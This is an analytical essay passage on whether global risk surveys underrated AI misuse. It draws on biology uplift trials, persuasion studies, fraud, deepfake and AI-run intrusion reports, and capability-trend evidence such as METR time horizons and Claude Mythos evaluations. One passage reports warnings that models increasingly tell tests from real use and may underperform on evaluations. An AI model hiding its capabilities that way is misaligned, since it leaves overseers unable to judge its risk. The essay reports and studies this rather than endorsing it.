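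A company would still have to convert the agency's estimate into an estimate of its own risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that automated attacks appear, and that if they do, they hit one firm in twenty. Each firm's risk is then 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%, so it should buy a precaution only if the price is less than 1.5% of the loss it would prevent.

The government did act in the same period. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for the security of AI systems, and that November it introduced a bill to put stricter duties on companies that essential services depend on. Neither was clearly a response to these warnings. The code mainly protects AI systems from attackers, whereas the agency had warned about attackers who use AI. Ministers had announced the bill in 2024, when ransomware was already reason enough for it.

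| Warning | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Near success | Moderate | Moderate among AI developers, significant failure among governments |
| University College London workshop, 2019 | Near success so far | Moderate | Unknown |
| National Cyber Security Centre, January 2024 | Near success | Near success | Moderate |
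| National Cyber Security Centre, May 2025 | Near success so far | Near success | Moderate |

The scores fit Dahl's argument fairly well. The analysts mostly understood the threat, but until 2024 they described it too generally for anyone to know when to act. Officials had some excuse for waiting, since in 2018 they could not have known which of the report's many scenarios to spend money on.

Cheap precautions are easier to justify. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before any large payment. If the rule costs $20,000 a year in staff time and would prevent a $25 million fraud, it is worth adopting when the chance of such a fraud is above 0.08% a year. A finance director who had heard only a rough account of the 2018 report could have justified the rule, especially as it also stops frauds that involve no AI.

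Unheeded warnings explain limited preparation better than they explain the survey rankings. Someone who had read the 2018 report closely could still have ranked frontier technologies last in autumn 2022, because the Forum asked only about harm on a global scale. This explanation best fits ENISA's 2023 panel, which ranked AI-enhanced cyberattacks low even though the earlier warnings were written for security specialists.

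### A public technology instead of a hidden enemy

Pearl Harbor is an imperfect guide to AI because Japan was trying to deceive the United States. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) observes that most research on strategic surprise assumes a state that hides its plans to attack. That leaves out threats that build up slowly or involve no military force. Researchers published papers about GPT-3 and programmers could try it, so recognising the threat should have been easier than finding a fleet keeping radio silence.

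However, some of the evidence is hidden, because criminals conceal how they work and AI companies keep some of their strongest models private. For example, an outsider in early 2026 could not have tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic revealed it.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, offer categories that suit AI better. They argue that a technology can surprise people at several points in its life:

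- **Emergence.** A discovery overturns what scientists thought possible.
- **Timing.** People expect the technology, but not yet. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence thought it would.
- **Application.** People find a use that nobody intended. Soldiers in Ukraine drop grenades from drones built for hobby photography.
- **Diffusion.** The technology spreads faster than rules can follow. Electric light took almost 70 years to reach most American homes, and AI chatbots spread far faster.
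- **Later effects.** Harm appears in another field or decades afterwards, as it did with asbestos.
- **Combination.** Several technologies together do what none could do alone. The internet reached ordinary people only because they also had personal computers and, later, smartphones.

ChatGPT was a surprise mainly because of how fast it spread, since programmers had used an earlier model from the same family for two years. The fake Biden calls were a surprise in how the technology was used, if they were a surprise at all, because voice imitation was on sale by 2018. AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad was a surprise in its timing. Survey questions about how severe a risk is don't distinguish between these kinds of surprise. Someone who expects a technology to be dangerous but slow to spread will give it the same low two-year score as someone who thinks it harmless.

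Langan Riekhof and Lin think that new technologies are now less likely to surprise people when they emerge, because papers, patents and commercial activity give ample notice. They see more danger in unplanned uses and long-term disruption. Their view is probably right about fraud, where the tools were public long before the crimes, but it is less convincing about capability. The forecasters of 2022 could read all the published research and still thought the Olympiad result very unlikely.

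Their main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which shocked American policymakers in January 2025 but not most AI researchers. Policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, partly because US export controls denied it the best chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software closely fitted to the chips they had, an old technique that had gone out of fashion as computing power got steadily cheaper. Researchers had followed China's progress through its publications, but Langan Riekhof and Lin say officials seldom talked to these researchers.

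DeepSeek looks like a failure of communication on Ikani's scale, but it is better evidence that nobody delivered a warning than that anyone ignored one. Proctor defines warning as explicit communication, and a paper that an official could have read is not a message to that official. The same caution applies to AI misuse before 2022, when there was plenty of public evidence but far fewer messages addressed to someone with the power to act.

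### Failures leave more evidence than successes

Anyone who studies disasters will find warnings that people ignored. It is much harder to find out how often similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. When leaders heed a warning and the attack doesn't come, the warning can look like a false alarm, and governments often keep their successes secret. Historians therefore seldom see the warnings that prevented an attack or the ones that were wrong.

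Kern and colleagues tested whether warning signs pile up before a failure. They used US diplomatic cables about Afghanistan and Iran from 1973 to 1979, the year of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iranian revolution. A language model turned each cable into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, so that cables about similar things had similar numbers. They then searched each 90-day period for cables unlike the rest, which they treated as signals in the noise. They also compared successive 30-day periods for sudden shifts in overall content, which they treated as dots that an analyst might have connected.

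If the familiar story were true, both should have been more common before the two upheavals than in the quiet mid-1970s. Kern and colleagues found that they were not consistently more common. The test covers only two cases and uses diplomatic messages rather than secret intelligence. Its results depend on the settings the researchers chose, and an odd cable is not necessarily an important one. The test can't show that there was no warning of either event, but it weakens the assumption that the warning signs are always there for anyone who looks.

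The same problem affects the record on AI. People remember the 2018 report because its scenarios about voices and video came true, and they have mostly forgotten its robot assassin scenario. A minister in 2018 would have had all of these scenarios in one document, as well as serious reports on many other threats, with nothing to show which would matter first.

Langan Riekhof and Lin agree with Betts that nobody can eliminate surprise. The claim is almost impossible to refute, since there will always be some surprise to support it, and people can easily misuse it as an excuse. Betts argued that failures will keep happening, which doesn't mean that any particular failure was unavoidable. The Hong Kong company could not have known which day the fraudsters would call, but a call-back rule would probably have saved its money. If some surprise is certain, both forecasting and preparing to absorb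 surprise deserve funding.

Langan Riekhof and Lin add that an emphasis on failed warnings suits policymakers because it lets them blame analysts for their own inaction. The two want reviews of technological surprises to ask why officials ignored warnings, why they had no contingency plans, and what losses the delay caused.

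## The opposing view: AI misuse lagged behind capability, so the surveys missed little

All three explanations assume that the surveys should have ranked AI higher. Sceptics reply that the surveys asked about harm, and that AI caused less harm, and caused it later, than the models' test scores implied. If they are right, the respondents who kept AI near the bottom of the two-year list judged the risk more accurately than people who followed the test results closely.

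Before a model that scores well on tests can be used to hurt someone, somebody has to want to do harm, get useful answers out of the model, and carry out whatever parts of the job a computer can't do. Faster progress on tests speeds up only some of these steps. Researchers have studied two of the most feared kinds of misuse, biological weapons and mass persuasion, in conditions closer to real life than a written test, and found much smaller effects in both cases. The sceptics' case is weaker for fraud, sexual deepfakes and hacking, where there is evidence from real victims.

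### The Active Site trial

By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match leading virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, wanted to know whether such a model gives beginners any uplift, meaning whether they do lab work better with it than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous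 requests.

Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody told them which procedures to follow or which materials to use, and the stock list included materials they didn't need. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants attempted three core tasks meant to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells and keep them alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

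| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rates in the bottom row are based on five successes in the internet group and four in the group with models. If one more person in the internet group had failed, the two rates would have been nearly equal. So the trial rules out a large effect, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

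The pooled results of all five tasks suggest that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through almost every procedure and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The sceptics can fairly claim that the uplift was modest, but "no uplift" would go too far.

None of the three annual surveys has a separate entry for AI-assisted biology. A low rank over two years looks right for this kind of misuse, at least for the models of 2025.

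### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before anyone knew it.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
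| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people finishing with the help of models, but only four did. Chance can't explain a gap that size. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although 17 people is a small sample and the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy.

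The forecasts look better as ratios of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25 for the whole sample, 2 for the superforecasters and 1.33 for the virologists. All three fall within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, and the virologists' ratio is almost the same as the 1.32 that the pooled analysis gives for the core tasks. The forecasters' clearest mistake was therefore greatly overestimating how many beginners could do this work, with or without AI.

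Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Parry and colleagues asked them about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small, but the trial covered only one route to an outbreak, an untrained person working alone.

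The forecasters said they would be worried if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would then be 0.7%. They didn't expect this to happen soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, and half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. They agreed closely even though the trial recorded only four successes out of 77, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2% to 13%, before allowing for better models. The forecasters overestimated the 2025 models and may now be underestimating later ones.

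### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Persuasion shows a similar gap between capability and misuse. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand and stood to win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to how much information an AI can deliver quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

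Participants in experiments like these have agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people simply use a chatbot. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

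Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate.

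Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now get hold of a highly persuasive machine, but that there is no evidence of it working outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence.

The field experiment covered one policy, and its chatbot argued only when the topic arose, so the effect may be small partly because users seldom raised it. A one-point shift could still matter in a close vote if a company used such a chatbot on tens of millions of people. We can also learn little from the experiment about the fake Biden calls, which relied on deception rather than argument.

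*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that found AI's harm to elections so far to be subtler than people had anticipated. This suggests that the World Economic Forum's respondents were early, and probably too worried, when they moved misinformation to first place in autumn 2023.

### Fraud and insurance losses

At a security conference in 2024, several specialists said that AI had not yet changed crime much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Pros Assess AI Threat Technology Readiness Levels* quotes Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro, who had seen little use of AI by attackers. Criminals could write clearer scam emails with it, but they weren't doing so on a large scale because the emails they wrote by hand still worked. Mikko Hypponen of the security company WithSecure said the technology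 for impersonating a finance director by video was good enough, "but we aren't seeing it yet".

It had already happened in the Hong Kong video-call fraud, which Clay mentions in the same article. That was a single case, so Hypponen may have been right about the general picture. But "we aren't seeing it" is weaker evidence than it sounds, even from someone whose job is to look.

Insurers have a more systematic record, because companies that lose money make claims. According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, published in July 2026, the number of confirmed AI-related losses was still limited, and on claims data alone AI would not rank among the main causes of loss. Six months earlier, Allianz's survey had ranked AI second among business risks. This suggests that the companies surveyed were worried about AI before it had caused many confirmed losses.

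However, Allianz also describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part that nobody can prove. A company that pays a false invoice usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Claims data would therefore show little sign of AI making fraud worse even if it were, so they are weak evidence for the sceptics. They also omit people, such as pensioners, who lose their savings and have no policy to claim on. Allianz expects losses to rise substantially, though as an insurer it has an interest in that forecast.

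Total losses avoid the problem of attribution but are a much cruder measure. Americans and others reported $4.2 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2020, $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Reported losses grew about 57% a year in the two years before ChatGPT and about 27% a year in the three years after it. Many things besides AI affect these totals, including the price of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to report. Still, if generative AI had transformed fraud, we might expect growth to have sped up, but it slowed.

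The scam specialists in Kelley and colleagues' study expected AI to change their field. A fraudster who used to spend months exchanging messages with a few lonely people can now supervise chatbots that write to many more. One specialist thought the low cost would tempt people who had never been fraudsters. They may well be right about the direction of change. But there is no evidence up to 2025 that the World Economic Forum's respondents underestimated the damage on a global scale, and the surveys look about right so far on impersonation fraud.

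### Sexual deepfakes

The sceptics' case is much weaker when the victims are private individuals. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held five day-long workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The child-safety experts said they were already dealing with AI-made abuse images. One had come across newly generated images of a victim who was abused years earlier and is now an adult. Others talked about teenagers using apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude ones.

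One expert said that the reports and material they had to assess grew by as much as a couple of hundred per cent in some years, while their resources did not grow. This figure covers all material, not only AI-generated material. Several participants also complained that speculative future dangers get attention and money ahead of current harm. An expert on violent extremism admitted to having made this mistake too.

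Workshop testimony can't show how many victims there are, and Kelley and colleagues caution that their experts should not be taken to represent the whole field. But on a single online forum in one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found about 3,000 AI-made ones that broke British law. The harm could therefore be counted at around the time the Forum, ENISA and Allianz were collecting answers for their first editions after ChatGPT.

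None of the three surveys had an entry for this harm, so its absence from the results doesn't show that respondents were slow to recognize it. The omission still matters, because readers who take AI's 30th place to mean that AI has done little harm will overlook these victims.

### AI-run intrusions

The record has changed most quickly in hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a campaign that the company detected only days before the Forum's 2025 survey closed. The campaign gave the sceptics some support, because the hackers broke into only a small number of their roughly 30 targets (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

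The cases from the following year are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse, that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage operator, whom Anthropic links to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organisations, took email from at least eight, and copied more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

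People Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group, broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A break-in at another supplier, in which Claude played a smaller part, exposed data from thousands of organisations. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

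The 200 customers shared one supplier, so they shouldn't be counted as 200 separate break-ins, and ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it used AI. Anthropic sees only its own users, chose these cases because they were notable, and has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives some idea of how common attempts are, but the count depends on how many the company catches and doesn't show how many did any damage.

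Even with those discounts, spies and criminals were both using AI to run attacks from start to finish three years after ENISA's 2023 panel. The panel had ranked AI-enhanced attacks 16th of 21 threats. It may still prove right about the damage by 2030, but it was late to recognize how these attacks would spread.

The low rank given by the Forum's autumn 2024 respondents is easier to defend. Their two-year forecast period ended in October 2026, after the thefts from thousands of organisations, but even those thefts fell short of the global harm that the Forum asked about.

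According to Anthropic's report, none of the hackers used the company's strongest models, the Mythos class, which have extra safeguards against hacking. Misuse did lag behind capability, as the sceptics argue, but the finding should also worry them, because older and weaker models were enough for the hackers.

### What a high score can warn of

Forecasters expected AI models to take years longer than they did to match expert virologists on the written test, but they overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory. These mistakes are compatible because a test score measures what a model can do alone with a clearly written question, while the help beginners get also depends on whether they know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and can do the work by hand.

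Language models do help beginners a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to the models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In Active Site's laboratory, most of that advantage disappeared. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Forty per cent of the participants with models never showed the model a photograph of their work. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

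Better advice also achieves little if it helps only with the easiest step and the others stay hard. If the three core tasks were independent, the success rates of the group that had models would imply a chance of completing all three of 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18, or about 2%. (The real figure was 5.2%, because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.) If AI made growing cells, the easiest task, completely reliable, the chance would rise only to 0.16 × 0.18, or about 2.9%.

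Experts seem to have expected AI to match the best virologists later than it did, and to have given that result too much weight. These errors partly cancelled out, so they may have done little harm to forecasts of the danger itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier biosecurity study, the median expert thought that the risk of a large epidemic would rise fivefold, from 0.3%, if AI matched the best virologists on a virology test. After AI did so, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, who still gave 0.3% as their first estimate. The comparison is rough, because they were a different group and their question was slightly broader.

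A model that can find its way through a computer network can also carry out most of an attack, because hacking is done entirely on computers and needs no laboratory work. A person supplies the target and motive. That probably explains why progress on hacking tests led to real attacks much faster than progress on virology tests led to laboratory skill. Persuasion falls somewhere in between, since a model can do all the talking but needs a willing listener.

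METR (2026) published the reflections of a member of the trial's team on how to use test scores. While models did worse than experts, AI companies could cite the scores as evidence that a model was not dangerous. They no longer can, because models now beat experts on most biology tests. The Active Site trial also showed that a high score doesn't establish danger, though it is a good reason to run a harder and more realistic test.

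Realistic tests also have drawbacks as warnings. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The results came out in February 2026 and describe models from the previous summer. METR adds that trials may understate what a model can do in the real world, where people have months to learn how to use it and others build tools on top of it. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

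How worrying a high score is therefore depends on what else the crime requires. A security specialist who had known in 2023 how fast AI's scores would rise would have had good reason to move AI-run intrusions well up ENISA's list, but much less reason to expect amateurs to be building viruses by 2025.

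## Were the capability shifts discontinuous?

Whether ENISA's 2023 panel could have predicted how fast AI's hacking scores would rise depends on whether progress was steady or sudden. If a skill improves steadily, anyone with a few years of test results can extend the trend to estimate roughly when it will reach a given level. A sudden jump makes that estimate too late, even if relying on the trend was reasonable.

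### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It divides the gain since the last data point by the previous yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

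The group applied this method to 38 trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, put explosives about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight. But many of the jumps appeared in patchy data, and only ten events clearly broke a well-formed trend by more than a century. The researchers also picked trends in which they expected to find jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

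AI Impacts studied two AI trends and found no sudden jump worth ten years of progress in either. The first was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The second was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, which helped set off the current AI boom. The second test is weak because there were only two earlier years to compare. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts wrote that no argument it had seen justified expecting a large jump in AI, but it acknowledged that many thinkers disagreed.

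The size of a jump depends on which past trend we extend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume that ships had been growing by a steady percentage each year. But their growth rate had been rising, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

A change of pace is also different from a jump, because a forecaster who keeps using the old rate is wrong by more each year, rather than by a fixed amount. For example, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

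A ten-year threshold is too coarse for language models, whose whole history is shorter than that. A jump of a few months can matter to an annual survey because it can happen between two editions.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that language models gain some skills suddenly as developers make them larger. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got almost nothing right, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. If skills appear like this, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from tests of smaller models.

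Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring, because some tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), while a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will succeed 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules.

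The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tests, models made little progress until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when they were scored on a continuous scale.

All-or-nothing and graded scores are both useful for predicting misuse. A hacker who fails at the last step usually steals nothing, so an all-or-nothing score better reflects the threat. A graded score is easier to extrapolate, because it shows improvement while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

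### Steady progress and sudden threats

Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the attack 60% of the time.

| Success on each step | All ten steps | All thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

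A security team that recorded only completed thirty-step attacks would see almost none while the model's success rate per step rose from 80% to 90%, then frequent successes soon afterwards. The team could have predicted this change by measuring the success rate per step, extrapolating the trend, and multiplying the rate across all thirty steps.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model gets one try. If the model can easily retry, the danger arrives sooner. A model that completes 11% of attacks has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, so a low score on a single attempt can understate the risk. But a failed attempt may alert the victim, and some crimes include steps that a computer can't do, as the trial with beginners in a biology laboratory showed.

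In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that current trends are consistent with further improvement up to 2030, but that progress could also level off or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. They call capabilities "jagged" because a model can excel at hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, so a trend in one skill is a poor guide to another.

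They also warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If newer models underperform on tests by more than older ones did, a trend extrapolated from test scores will also rise too slowly.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is suited to extrapolation because it covers models going back to 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has more than a hundred software tasks, and that it paid skilled people to do most of them and timed their work. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a chosen success rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon at 50% success was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person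 between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated growth rate rose. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

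The difference between the two rates may explain why the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast from spring 2026 looked too low within weeks. Doubling every seven months, the 20 April figure of 1.5 hours would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is what the median expert predicted. Doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.5 hours. We don't know how the experts reached their forecast, but it looks like a careful continuation of the older trend.

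At the faster rate, the horizon would have doubled by early August. Claude Mythos Preview had doubled it by May, only a few months early. But the faster rate was not an obvious choice, because the post it came from also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

METR's measure is also becoming less useful for long time horizons. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its tasks also have clearer instructions than most real work and results that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier tasks.

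### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker needs both skills, because someone who finds a flaw may not be able to exploit it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found strong evidence for a leap in the ability to exploit security flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, which had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they relied on tests of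 an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies may have found more flaws because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

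Mythos Preview made a smaller jump on a general measure of ability than on the hacking index. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch's general index, which combines many tests. According to company figures quoted in readers' comments on *Over eight months of progress in two*, the score had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the trend, or less than a month ahead.

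The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview did not break the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time that had passed, but that being able to increase size again was effectively a break. Opus 4.7, a smaller model, returned to the old trend line, which fits this explanation and suggests that an outsider who knew how much larger Anthropic's next model would be could have predicted some of the jump. Anthropic had not published that information.

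Mowshowitz also thinks that the model crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening, and Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, describes a dangerous threshold effect. The best evidence for a threshold comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, the model broke through the whole network in three of ten attempts. No other model had done so in ten attempts.

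This result is expected on a task with many steps, where a modest gain on each step can turn no successes into several. It doesn't prove that the other models were far behind, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all of ten attempts about a third of the time.

### Faster progress inside Anthropic

A company that uses AI to improve its AI could change the pace of progress without any single noticeable jump. METR looked for this kind of acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on models, computing power and staff.

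METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is that the company's general index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that more computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with the research.

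A company that progresses at 1.9 times its old speed for a year covers what would have taken 1.9 years, which puts it almost eleven months ahead of the old trend line. That gap is larger than the one Epoch measured for Mythos Preview, and it will keep growing if the pace holds. At 1.4 times the old speed, the gap after a year is about five months.

The public could have seen signs of this in spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's published estimates, which put growth at 1.86 times the earlier rate if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, close to the 1.9 that METR reported in November. If the change began with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the estimate was 4.28 times, because the later rate then depended almost entirely on one model. The post reasonably concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

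The private evidence would have helped in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote that month. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It added that exceeding two seemed plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

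Outsiders still can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, but anyone who wants to extrapolate has only a single number and a wide range.

### Open problems in mathematics

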